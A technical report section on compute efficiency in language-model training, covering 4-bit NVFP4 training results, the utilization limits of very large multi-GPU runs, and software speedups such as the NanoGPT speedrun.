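The first long test trained that 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, but it could not measure a speedup because it only simulated 4-bit training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the test rounded the numbers and then multiplied them in 16-bit. NVIDIA then used the chips' 4-bit units to train the two larger Nemotron 3 models, Super and Ultra. Ultra has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

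*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined techniques from several groups, including a more accurate replacement for stochastic rounding. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measured both speed and quality on GB200s. The table gives training loss relative to the baseline.

| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Baseline | Extra loss | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
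| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12B | 10T | 8-bit | Under 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end | Simulated |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8B | 1T | 16-bit | About 1.5% | Simulated |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 8B active, sparse | 1T | 16-bit | Under 0.6% | – |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550B, sparse | 20T | 16-bit branches | Under 0.4% on average | – |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8B | 1T | 16-bit | Under 1.2% | – |
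| Agrusa and colleagues | 30B, sparse | 1T | 16-bit | Under 0.81% | – |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, NVIDIA's kernels | 8B | 160B | 16-bit | 1.34% | 1.47 |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, fastest recipe with a Hadamard transform | 8B | 160B | 16-bit | 2.11% | 1.98 |

The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra probably understates the harm from 4-bit training. NVIDIA had no 16-bit run of that size for comparison, so its engineers copied the partly trained model at three points and trained each copy in 16-bit for another 74 billion tokens. Each copy had already been trained in 4-bit up to that point. For two copies, the gap between the formats was still widening at the end, when it reached 0.33% and 0.34%. For the third, it shrank to 0.03%, but only while the loss was diverging in both formats. Switching to 16-bit did not stop the divergence, so 4-bit arithmetic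 was probably not sustaining it.

Short tests can also mislead. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that their 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4-bit diverged only after 300 billion tokens. The last two loss gaps in the table come from runs of only 160 billion tokens, with one run per recipe. The speedups beside them come from separate, much shorter tests.

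Closing even a 1% loss gap can take much more training. In NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter comparison, MXFP4 had a gap of about 2.5% and NVFP4 about 1.5%, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to make up that difference of about one percentage point. At the same rate, closing a gap of 1.34% would take 1.36^1.34 ≈ 1.5 times as many tokens, enough to cancel the whole speedup of 1.47, and closing Ultra's 0.4% gap would take 13% more tokens. These estimates are only a rough guide, since the extra training needed per percentage point depends on the model's size and how long it has already trained.

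It is less clear that 4-bit training reduces performance on benchmark tasks. The 4-bit version of the 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the 8-bit version scored 62.62%, but the 4-bit version was almost three points worse at coding. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that when NVIDIA's engineers switched another model to 8-bit near the end of training, its loss improved but its task accuracy did not. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, the recipe with 2.11% extra training loss had a slightly lower loss than the 16-bit model on separate validation text. Whether 4-bit training needs more operations for equal performance therefore depends on the measure of performance, and there is little evidence so far.

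### Why a fourfold peak gives at most a twofold speedup

The measured speedups are far below the fourfold rise in peak throughput, partly because of the extra work of finding scale factors, rounding the numbers and rearranging them for the matrix units. NVFP4 can't finish this work without the largest value in the whole matrix, while MXFP4 can finish each block of 32 numbers separately. The fastest recipes combined these steps with neighbouring operations, which avoided trips to memory. They also processed twice as many sequences at a time on each GPU as the 16-bit run did, which may account for some of the speedup.

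Another reason is that not everything runs in 4-bit. Of the model's 57.9 billion operations per token, attention and the output layer account for about 16 billion, and these stay in 16-bit. At the GB200's peak rates, the minimum time per token is:

- Everything in 16-bit: 57.9 billion / 2,500 trillion = 23.2 microseconds.
- Mixed formats: 16.0 billion / 2,500 trillion + 41.9 billion / 10,000 trillion = 10.6 microseconds.

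If utilization stayed the same, training would therefore be only 2.2 times as fast. The recipe with a speedup of 1.98 came close to this limit, and its utilization depends heavily on the choice of peak:

| Peak used | 16-bit run | 4-bit recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 44% | 86% |
| 4-bit | – | 22% |
| Mixed, by the format of each operation | 44% | 39% |

The 86% figure measures useful speed well, but not how busy the chip was, and better software could push it above 100%. The 22% figure makes the run look wasteful because it assumes that attention runs in 4-bit arithmetic. Only the figure based on the mixed peak shows that the engineers came close to holding utilization constant.

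### Hardware or algorithms?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Byrnes, describes a hypothetical company that buys chips supporting a shorter number format. Its staff work out how to train in that format without losing much quality, and its costs fall by a factor of 1.3. Byrnes would count this as a hardware gain, because the company switched to chips with a higher peak performance per dollar.

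Suppose a company trained at 40% utilization on its old chips, then switches to new ones that cost the same and have the same 16-bit peak, but also have 8-bit units with twice that peak. The company can record the same gain from 8-bit training in two ways.

| Factor | Counted as hardware | Counted as algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Peak per dollar | × 2 (8-bit peak) | × 1 (16-bit peak) |
| Utilization | × 0.65 (from 40% to 26%) | × 1 (40%, as before) |
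| New training method | × 1 | × 1.3 |
| Training per dollar | × 1.3 | × 1.3 |

Each column is consistent on its own, but an analyst who combined the doubled peak from one with the new method from the other would get 2.6, twice the real gain.

The first column also doesn't show how much the staff's software work improved utilization. If they had kept the old 16-bit program, the new chip would have run at 20% of its 8-bit peak. As defined for the other cases, the loss at fixed software is a factor of 0.5 and the software recovery is a factor of 1.3, for a net factor of 0.65. An outsider would see only the net change, a drop in utilization of about a third.

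The case for crediting the methods is that low-precision units are of little use for training until someone finds a way to train with them. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own kernels if earlier 8-bit schemes had been stable enough to save money. None of the earlier schemes it reviews used scaling groups as small as 128. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since closed developers may have trained in 8-bit without saying so. The evidence is better for 4-bit, because models in controlled tests diverged when the engineers left out the 16-bit layers.

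The methods also give no speedup without the chips. On a GPU with only 16-bit units, DeepSeek's scaling groups would add work and save no arithmetic time. Because neither the chips nor the methods give a speedup alone in this example, no experiment can divide the factor of 1.3 between them. The boundary between software and hardware also shifts from one generation of chips to the next. DeepSeek's programmers applied scale factors for small groups of numbers in software because the H800's matrix units could not, and they asked manufacturers to build the feature in. The matrix units in the next generation, Blackwell, have it.

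Counting the gain as compute is more practical, because the usual estimates of training compute already include it. Epoch AI's rule of 6 × parameters × tokens has no term for the number format, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* treats 8-bit operations the same way when it divides by the 16-bit peak, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* does so with 4-bit operations. US export controls instead multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits, which gives the H100 the same score in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

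If a study counts operations in all number formats equally and plots performance against them, faster arithmetic appears only as more compute. Any loss of quality makes a low-precision model look slightly less efficient than a 16-bit model with the same operation count. The methods that made 4-bit training possible would then look like a small step backwards in algorithms. Lowering precision also cannot keep making arithmetic faster because, as Byrnes points out, a number cannot have less than one bit, and four bits can be halved only twice before reaching that limit.

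## How large a run can grow before utilization falls

Developers can shorten number formats only a few more times, but they can keep adding GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked whether a training run can grow so large that no way of dividing the work keeps the GPUs busy. Testing this directly would take millions of GPUs, so they built a simulator. For a run of a given size, it searches for the smallest cluster that can finish in a set time, usually three months, and for the best way to divide the work. The utilization losses that Fernandez and colleagues measured on up to 2,048 GPUs depended heavily on how the work was divided. The simulator uses the best division at every size, so a better one could not avoid the losses it predicts.

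### Why traffic outgrows the network

The simulated model is a stack of L blocks. Each block multiplies its input by two matrices, one that widens it from d numbers per token to f and one that narrows it back to d. The dense version has 2 × L × d × f parameters. In the sparse version, each block has several of these matrix pairs, called experts, and each token uses one pair. The model leaves out the comparison of tokens in attention and some small operations, because matrix products account for most of the arithmetic.

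For a batch of b tokens, the parallelism methods move these amounts of data across the whole cluster in each training step:

| Method | What it divides | Numbers moved per step |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | 2 × parameters × (copies − 1) |
| Tensor | The matrices | about 8 × b × L × √(d × f × slices) |
| Pipeline | The layers | 2 × b × d × (stages − 1) |
| Expert | The experts | 2 × b × d × (L − 1) × (1 − 1/groups) |

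When a developer splits a training run across more GPUs, each GPU needs more data per operation, even though total bandwidth grows in proportion if each GPU has the same network links as before. In data parallelism, a GPU receives almost two numbers per parameter at every step, however many copies of the model there are. Doubling the number of copies while keeping the batch the same halves each GPU's arithmetic, so it has to receive the same amount of data in half the time. In tensor parallelism, data per operation grows more slowly. With four times as many slices, each GPU does a quarter of the arithmetic and receives half the data. With either method, transfers eventually take longer than computation as the number of GPUs grows.

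Communication between GPUs grows more slowly as GPUs are added if the work is divided along several dimensions at once. Suppose 64 GPUs share the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The work can be divided along the rows of the first matrix, the columns of the second, or the dimension they share. Over the forward and backward passes, cutting one dimension into k pieces moves 2n² × (k − 1) numbers between GPUs. Cutting a single dimension into 64 pieces moves 2n² × 63 numbers, while cutting each of the three dimensions into 4 pieces moves 2n² × (3 + 3 + 3), one seventh as many.

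For a dense model with a fixed batch on a large cluster, the way to use 16 times as many GPUs with the least network traffic is to double the number of copies of the model, double the pipeline stages and quadruple the tensor slices. Total traffic then roughly doubles. If the developer only added copies, data-parallel traffic would grow about sixteenfold.

### Idle time in the pipeline

Pipeline parallelism needs little bandwidth, but GPUs stand idle while the pipeline fills and empties. Let the pipeline have p stages, and let the program cut each batch into m microbatches. In the forward pass, the last stage waits p − 1 turns for the first microbatch to arrive and then works for m turns. The backward pass is the mirror image. The idle share of the total time is therefore

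(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 64 microbatches, GPUs are idle for 15/79, or 19%, of the total time. With 16 microbatches, they are idle for 15/31, or 48%. (Meta's formula for Llama 3.1, in an earlier section, divides idle time by computing time instead.) Splitting the batch into more microbatches reduces idle time, but each GPU must then read its parameters from memory more often and does less arithmetic per read.

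Interleaving reduces idle time without smaller pieces. Suppose the model has 64 layers. Instead of giving the first stage layers 1 to 4, the program can give it layers 1, 17, 33 and 49, and distribute the rest the same way. Each microbatch then goes through the pipeline four times. A turn takes a quarter as long, so the pipeline also fills in a quarter of the time. With i groups of layers per stage, and at least as many microbatches as stages, the idle share becomes

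(p − 1) / (p − 1 + i × m)

For 16 stages, 16 microbatches and four groups, the idle fraction is 15 / (15 + 64), or 19% again. However, a token's data now cross between stages 63 times in each forward pass instead of 15. The extra communication is usually worthwhile because pipeline traffic is small to begin with.

Zero-bubble schedules can remove the idle time altogether. In the backward pass, each stage calculates two gradients (*OptPipe*, 2025). The previous stage needs the gradient for the stage's input before it can start, but the gradient for the stage's own parameters isn't needed until those parameters are updated. Conventional schedules treat the two calculations as a single task. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) separated them and scheduled the parameter gradients for times when the GPU would have been idle. This made training up to 23% faster than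 a standard schedule with similar memory use.

The schedule with no idle time needs about twice the memory of the interleaved schedule and at least 2p − 1 microbatches for p stages, or 31 for 16 stages. Other microbatches may also pass through a stage between the two halves of a backward pass, so the program cannot free memory in the usual order and must track which saved results belong to which microbatch, according to *Explicit State and Resource Contracts for Low-Precision Pipeline Parallel Training* (2026). The schedule changes the systems code but not the mathematics of training.

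### The critical batch size

Data and pipeline parallelism both cut up the batch, so a larger batch would let developers use more GPUs without making each one's share too small. But a larger batch is only useful up to a point. At each step, the program estimates from the batch how to change the parameters. While this estimate is noisy, doubling the batch lets the model reach the same loss in about half as many steps. Once the estimate is precise, further examples add little. The critical batch size marks the transition. McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for it in 2018:

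improvement per step = largest possible improvement / (1 + c / b)

Doubling the batch from a tenth of the critical batch size makes each step 1.83 times as effective. Doubling it from the critical size makes each step 1.33 times as effective, and doubling it from ten times the critical size makes each step only 1.05 times as effective. A developer could keep a huge cluster busy by enlarging the batch far beyond the critical size. MFU would stay high, but the model would therefore learn much less from each operation.

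How fast the critical size grows with the run is thus a central assumption. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that it should rise as the loss approaches its minimum, because it takes more examples to find a better model's remaining errors. Combined with DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, this implies that the critical size grows with only the sixth root of compute. The law also calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a run with 64 times as many operations uses 8 times as many tokens. Its batch can only double, so it needs four times as many steps, and each step has to be four times as fast if the run must finish in the same time.

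In their baseline, a run of 3 × 10²³ operations uses a batch of 4.2 million tokens, and each step can take 33 seconds if the run lasts three months. At 2 × 10²⁸ operations, the batch grows to 27 million tokens, but the run needs almost 10 million steps, so each must finish in 0.8 seconds.

### Latency

The layers of a model also have to run in order. Each matrix product takes some minimum time to start the kernel, fetch the data and exchange results, however many GPUs share it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a floor of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix product on one A100. Network delays are similar, so they assume 9 microseconds in total. This minimum hardly matters at present. They estimate that one matrix product in training Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, took about a millisecond on an A100.

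Adding GPUs can make up for a lack of bandwidth, but it lowers utilization. If the developer divides the work in the best way, 16 times as many GPUs might run at half the utilization, which still makes training eight times as fast. Once latency limits training speed, extra GPUs don't speed up training at all, so doubling their number halves utilization.

This gives an upper limit on the size of a run, whatever its utilization. Take 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens. Both would be larger in a very large model, but only their ratio matters here, and the two seem to grow at similar rates. Each block has two matrix products in each direction:

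- Shortest possible step: 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.
- Steps in three months: 7.9 million seconds / 3.6 milliseconds ≈ 2.2 billion.
- Tokens: 2.2 billion × 4 million ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁵.
- Parameters, at 20 tokens each: 4.4 × 10¹⁴.
- Operations: 6 × 4.4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.8 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.3 × 10³¹.

To reach this size, the developer would have to use the fastest pipeline schedule instead of the most efficient one. At the same latency, an efficient schedule would limit the run to about a ninth of that size, or 3 × 10³⁰ operations.

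### Results for a three-month run

On H100s, bandwidth becomes a problem well before latency does. Treat a node of eight H100s as one large processor that holds a square piece of each matrix with s rows. For every t tokens it processes, it performs 6s²t multiply-adds and receives about 8st numbers. A node can perform 3.96 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds and receive 2 × 10¹¹ numbers per second, so the two take equally long when

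s = (4 × 3.96 × 10¹⁵) / (3 × 2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 26,400

With smaller pieces, the node waits for the network. Memory bandwidth sets a similar minimum of 591 tokens at a time. Together, the two minimums cap the number of nodes that can usefully share a model. For a dense model with 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens, the cap corresponds to a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Finishing that run in three months would take about 2.5 million H100s at their peak rate, or more than 6 million at 40% utilization.

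The full simulation gives the same figure. Its threshold is the size at which utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain, so the figure marks the start of the decline in utilization. The table also includes hypothetical improvements to the H100's network.

| Hardware | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
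| H100, a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, NVLink speed across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The H100's limit is slightly below the A100's because arithmetic speed improved more than network speed between the two chips. Lowering latency and increasing bandwidth together raises the limit much more than doing either alone. A tenfold cut in latency is probably close to the most that technology like today's allows.

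These limits are uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction, because they depend on the square of most of the inputs. In the simplified formulas, the largest run grows with

(batch size × training time / number of layers)²

Doubling the batch, doubling the training time or halving the number of layers would therefore each allow a run four times as large. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times. A wider model with fewer layers lets the GPUs do more work in parallel, but there is little research on how much worse it would perform. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph took their rule for depth from the models in the Chinchilla study, which was not designed to measure this.

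Batch size has the largest effect on how large a run can grow. DeepSeek's researchers found in 2024 that the best batch size grew roughly with the cube root of compute. If the simulation assumes this growth instead of growth with the sixth root, the limit on H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Money would run out before a run reached the higher limit, since even 10³⁰ operations would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

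Most of the other simplifications also make the limits too high. In the simulation, GPUs never fail, tokens spread evenly among the experts, and the network carries no extra traffic for attention. Developers often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. In the formulas for dense models, the limits are inversely proportional to that number, so 40 tokens per parameter would halve them unless the extra data allowed a larger batch.

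### How close current runs are

The 2024 study predicted that utilization would fall at about 100 times the compute of the largest run at the time. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a fortieth of the 2 × 10²⁸ limit. That estimate is at least as old as September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, runs would grow by a factor of 40 in 2.3 years and reach the limit around the start of 2028.

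Vladimir Nesov reached a similar date from the size of data centres. In *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), he infers 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026, 6 × 10²⁷ for 2027 and 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028. No developer has confirmed these numbers. Nesov assumes 40% utilization at every size, so his estimates can't show whether utilization will fall as runs grow. He also assumes 8-bit training, while the limits above are for 16-bit. If the chips also stored and sent every number in 8 bits, the bandwidth limit would be about four times as high.

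The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In three months at 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. A run at a single site could therefore come within a factor of four of the H100 limit.

But that limit applies to nodes of eight GPUs, and newer systems connect many more at full speed. For the 72-GPU GB200 rack, the same bandwidth formula gives a limit of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, 17 times the H100's, assuming the H100's bandwidth per GPU between racks. This is only a rough extension of the 2024 calculation, but it suggests that racks have postponed the decline by a year or two at current growth rates. Nesov expects much larger systems later in the decade, in which eight linked racks would hold 590 terabytes of fast memory. A GB200 rack holds 14. Once the bandwidth limit rises above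 about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, latency becomes the tighter constraint.

### New evidence on batch size

Since 2024, several groups have measured how the critical batch size changes. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that it grows as a power of the number of training tokens, D. It also quotes an earlier fit of 22.91 × D^0.47 for a 302-million-parameter model. In that earlier work, model size made little difference when D was fixed. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise cites a 2025 finding that the critical batch size rises with compute mainly because larger runs use more data.

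If the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, the fit implies that the critical batch grows with compute to the power of 0.235. That lies between the sixth root in the baseline and the cube root in DeepSeek's rule. For a run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations, the fit gives a batch of about 136 million tokens, five times the baseline's 27 million. A batch five times as large would raise the limit about 25-fold if the number of layers stayed the same. But these estimates extrapolate from a very small model to one with about 13 trillion parameters.

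Other results are harder to extend to large runs. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) tracked the critical batch size during the training of two Olmo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In both, it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers therefore started a 1-billion-parameter run with small batches and enlarged them as training progressed. The model reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps. But the plateau suggests that developers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely just by training for longer.

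The training method also matters. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached almost the same loss with every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, after the researchers tuned the size of the parameter updates for each. The earlier fit gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens for that much data. The definitions of "critical" differ, so this is only weak evidence that the newer method tolerates larger batches.

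DeepSeek's cube-root rule may also not hold for the critical batch size, because DeepSeek fitted the optimal batch size and the two need not grow at the same rate. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) explains that the optimal size gives the best final performance, while the critical size concerns the trade-off between speed and efficiency.

### Synchronizing less often

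Developers can also have the copies in data parallelism combine their updates less often than at every step. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), each copy trains separately for a number of steps between updates to the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted scaling laws for this method, which predicted that it would often reach a lower loss than ordinary data parallelism with the same number of tokens. Further training runs confirmed the prediction. Total communication fell by a factor of more than 100.

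DiLoCo makes it much easier to spread a run over several data centres with slow links between them. It does less for the limits above, because it only reduces traffic between copies of the model. The GPUs that share one copy still have to exchange partial results in every layer, and the layers still run in order. DiLoCo would help with those limits mainly if it let developers use more copies, and so process more tokens at once, without wasting operations.

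DiLoCo also changes what the model learns, unlike a faster kernel or a better pipeline schedule. So do the other ways to raise the latency limit without faster hardware. Systems code can hide transfers and fill idle time, but it cannot make a larger batch more informative or make a model work as well with fewer layers. To keep utilization from falling beyond that limit, developers would need new training methods and model designs as well as better code. For example, an optimizer that allowed batches four times as large without reducing model quality would raise the limit sixteenfold. The resulting gain in utilization would count as compute, like any other such gain, even though it came from a better training method.

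## Newer software on unchanged hardware

In most of the cases so far, faster chips or larger clusters lowered utilization while new software raised it. When the hardware is unchanged, the software has no such loss to offset, and any speedup comes from the software. The speedup alone doesn't show how much comes from using the GPUs better and how much from needing fewer operations.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

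The most detailed public record of this kind is *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), an open competition to train a language model on eight H100s, as fast as possible, to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The target comes from llm.c, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In 2024 llm.c reproduced the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in 45 minutes. Entrants may change the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the kernels, but they must train on the same stream of text and submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

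According to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, 36 people had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The fastest time reported by mid-June was 77.34 seconds, 35 times as fast as Karpathy's program. An automated research system from the company Recursive Superintelligence produced this result, according to a post listed on Backlist (2026).

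| Record | Date | Minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's llm.c |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 | Newer architectural details |
| 7 | October 2024 | 12.0 | A newer version of PyTorch, the software framework |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 | A new attention program and much longer sequences |
| 20 | January 2025 | 2.99 | Several changes to attention and the optimizer |
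| 77 | March 2026 | 1.43 | – |
| – | June 2026 | 1.29 | Improvements from Recursive's system |

The recorded time excludes compiling the program, which takes about five minutes the first time, longer than the training itself. Entrants once used a compiler option that saved about 3 seconds of training but added about 25 minutes of compilation, and Jordan banned it after record 21. The option wasted time overall in a three-minute run, but the same 1.7% saving would shorten a three-month run by about a day and a half. The value of an optimization therefore depends on how long the program will run, which is one reason that large developers can justify work that nobody would do for a small model.

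Machines with the same model of GPU also differ in speed. In a July 2026 study of the speedrun, METR describes a contributor who ran the existing record program, officially timed at 86.10 seconds, and measured 86.74. The contributor's new version took 86.22 seconds, which was slower than the official record but 0.52 seconds faster than the contributor's own run of the old program. The maintainer subtracted those 0.52 seconds from the official time and recorded 85.58.

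### Fewer operations or faster ones

The time a run takes is the number of operations divided by the number the GPUs perform per second. Any speedup therefore splits into two factors:

speedup = (old operations / new operations) × (new rate / old rate)

The first factor is operation efficiency, and the second combines gains from higher utilization and shorter number formats. The competition publishes times but no operation counts, so Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), had two AI systems, Claude and Codex, estimate the tokens and operations for each record from its log. By these estimates, the second factor was only about 1.1 over the whole period from 2024 to 2026. Since the total speedup was 31-fold, the number of operations must have fallen about 28-fold.

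The factor of 1.1 comes from dividing two large numbers, so a modest error in either could change the conclusion. If the estimates overstated the fall in operations by 20%, the true second factor would be 1.3, and if they understated it by 20%, the GPUs would have become slower at performing operations. Gundlach also had Claude assign each record to a category such as "architecture" or "optimizer", and architecture was the largest source of gains in this classification. He spot-checked the results and found them fair, but the method allows only one category per record, and many records combine several changes.

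Jordan's figures allow a rough check on the first eight months. Karpathy's program needed 10 billion tokens, and the early 2025 version needed 0.73 billion.

- Fall in tokens: 10 / 0.73 = 13.7.
- Fall in time: 45 / 3 = 15.
- Rise in tokens per second: 15 / 13.7 = 1.1.

This agrees with Gundlach and doesn't rely on an AI system's reading of the logs. However, it still only checks tokens. The later model had extra embeddings and one fewer attention layer, so its operations per token were different.

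The small factor is also a net change, and the list of records includes larger speedups. Record 6 spread the extra work of the Muon optimizer over the eight GPUs, which cut training time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. Record 7 upgraded PyTorch (13.1 to 12.0), and record 10 stored intermediate results in 16-bit (8.2 to 7.8). Together they made training 1.33 times as fast. If they left the number of tokens unchanged, all the other changes of those eight months must have lowered the token rate by nearly a fifth, because the overall rate rose by only a tenth. Some of those changes required more operations per token, and some probably made the GPUs less efficient. Here, too, part of the systems work made up for losses, but these losses came from changes to the model and the training method.

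The two kinds of gain can depend closely on each other, as they do in Muon, which rescales the matrix of proposed changes to a layer's parameters so that the changes are about equally large in every direction. Jordan estimates that this makes training about 1.5 times as data-efficient. Singular value decomposition, the textbook way to rescale the matrix, would have been too slow to be useful. Muon instead approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication in 16-bit precision, which GPUs do quickly, and the extra work takes less than 2% of the training time. In an operation count, the whole gain appears as a reduction in the tokens needed, although the method was only worth using because someone found a version that runs fast on the chip.

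The speedrun also has a medium track, which started from a GPT-2 model of 350 million parameters and has a target loss of 2.92. Gundlach finds a larger gap between the fall in operations and the fall in time on this track than on the small one, though fewer operations still explain most of the progress. The two tracks are hard to compare because the first medium record lacks the information needed to count operations, so his series starts from a later one. Most of the medium track's progress also came in a single step, when entrants carried over techniques from the small track.

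Gundlach also cites earlier work by Parker Whitfill, who found that reducing the number of operations produced larger gains than other improvements, though those were also substantial. According to METR, Whitfill's comparison starts from the original 2019 GPT-2, so it includes the gains from switching to 16-bit arithmetic and adopting FlashAttention. The speedrun's starting program already used both.

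### The room left in the 2024 program

That is the main objection to reading much into the factor of 1.1, and Gundlach raises it himself. Karpathy's program already had fused kernels, which combine several operations so that the data make fewer trips to memory, as well as FlashAttention and compiled code. Its utilization can be estimated from the published figures, leaving out attention:

- Tokens per second: 10 billion / 2,700 = 3.7 million.
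- Operations per second: 6 × 124 million × 3.7 million ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁵.
- Combined 16-bit peak of eight H100s: 7.9 × 10¹⁵.
- MFU: about 35%.

A program with perfect utilization performing the same operations in 16-bit would have been 2.9 times as fast as the starting program. One that reached 55% utilization, about the best published figure for large runs, would have been 1.6 times as fast. At least a factor of 11 in the 31-fold speedup therefore had to come from fewer operations or shorter number formats. The speedrun is strong evidence that operation efficiency could be improved a lot at this scale, but weak evidence about how much utilization matters when the starting software is poor.

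Entrants also avoid the utilization losses that grow with scale, because all eight GPUs fit in one node and each can easily hold a model of 124 million parameters. Much of the parallelism work described in earlier sections would not help here. Gundlach argues that such work mostly makes larger models practical and does less to make existing ones cheaper. If that is right, a contest that fixes the size of the model can't measure its value. In other measurements, though, utilization on large clusters has fallen and recovered enough that this work must also affect the cost of training.

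Some of the savings in operations may not carry over to larger models either. Jordan expects some tricks not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. In October 2024 he enlarged the speedrun model to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. It matched that GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program. The cost was 2.5 times lower, whereas the small version at that time trained 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as its baseline. The two comparisons use different targets, so the difference between them is only weak evidence that the savings shrink at larger scale.

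### Benchmarks repeated on the same GPUs

The MLPerf training benchmark could in principle provide the same kind of evidence for larger machines. If a company entered the same system with the same number of GPUs in two successive rounds, any difference in training time would be due to software. The headline results don't isolate that difference, because a new record may come from more GPUs, newer GPUs or better software. NVIDIA's summary of the June 2026 round gives the fastest time for each model, such as 7.07 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GPUs in GB200 racks. It also gives 2.02 minutes for DeepSeek-V3 on 8,192 GPUs in the newer GB300 racks, but that model was new to the benchmark, so there is no earlier result for comparison.

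NVIDIA's own performance figures on unchanged GPUs, some of which came up in the comparison of chip generations, are more useful:

| GPU and model | Period | Speedup from software |
|---|---|---|
| H100, GPT-3 | During 2024 | 1.59 |
| H100, Llama 3 70B | September 2025 to February 2026 | 1.01 |
| GB200, Llama 3 70B | September 2025 to February 2026 | 1.09 |
| GB200, DeepSeek-V3 | February to June 2026 | 1.22 |

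The rows cover three models, and NVIDIA doubled the batch size in the two Llama comparisons, so the results don't form a single curve. But they suggest that gains on a given chip shrink as its software matures, since performance on the H100 had almost stopped improving by early 2026, while it was still improving on the newer GB200. Measurements on a fixed GPU therefore show a large software gain only if they start early in the chip's life.

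### How the starting point sets the multiplier

Byrnes makes the same point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, using guesses instead of measurements. He thinks optimizing a slapdash program for a fixed machine and training setup could improve it by a factor of perhaps 20. After many months, when the easy improvements are gone, he would still expect a factor of about 3 from a long tail of smaller ones. If both guesses refer to the same final program, the first months of work contributed a factor of about 20 / 3, or 6.7.

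To gain 20-fold from utilization alone, a program must start at 5% utilization or less, and to gain threefold it must start at 33% or less. Some programs do start below 5%, such as NVIDIA's early JAX program for the GB300. But a developer who has already trained several models on a chip is unlikely to be near 5%, and Byrnes's threefold gain would bring such a developer close to the theoretical maximum unless a shorter number format contributed to the gain.

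The starting point matters just as much for operation efficiency. METR sorted the speedrun's records by the origin of the idea, with help from an AI system. Techniques imported directly from papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, techniques that entrants adapted from existing work contributed 3.0, and inventions contributed 1.6. All but one of the first 20 records, up to January 2025, used imported or adapted techniques. Most of the 31-fold speedup therefore measures how far a GPT-2 recipe had fallen behind the published state of the art by 2024. Measured from record 21, which took 3.0 minutes after Jordan changed the timing rules, the speedup by March 2026 was only 2.1-fold.

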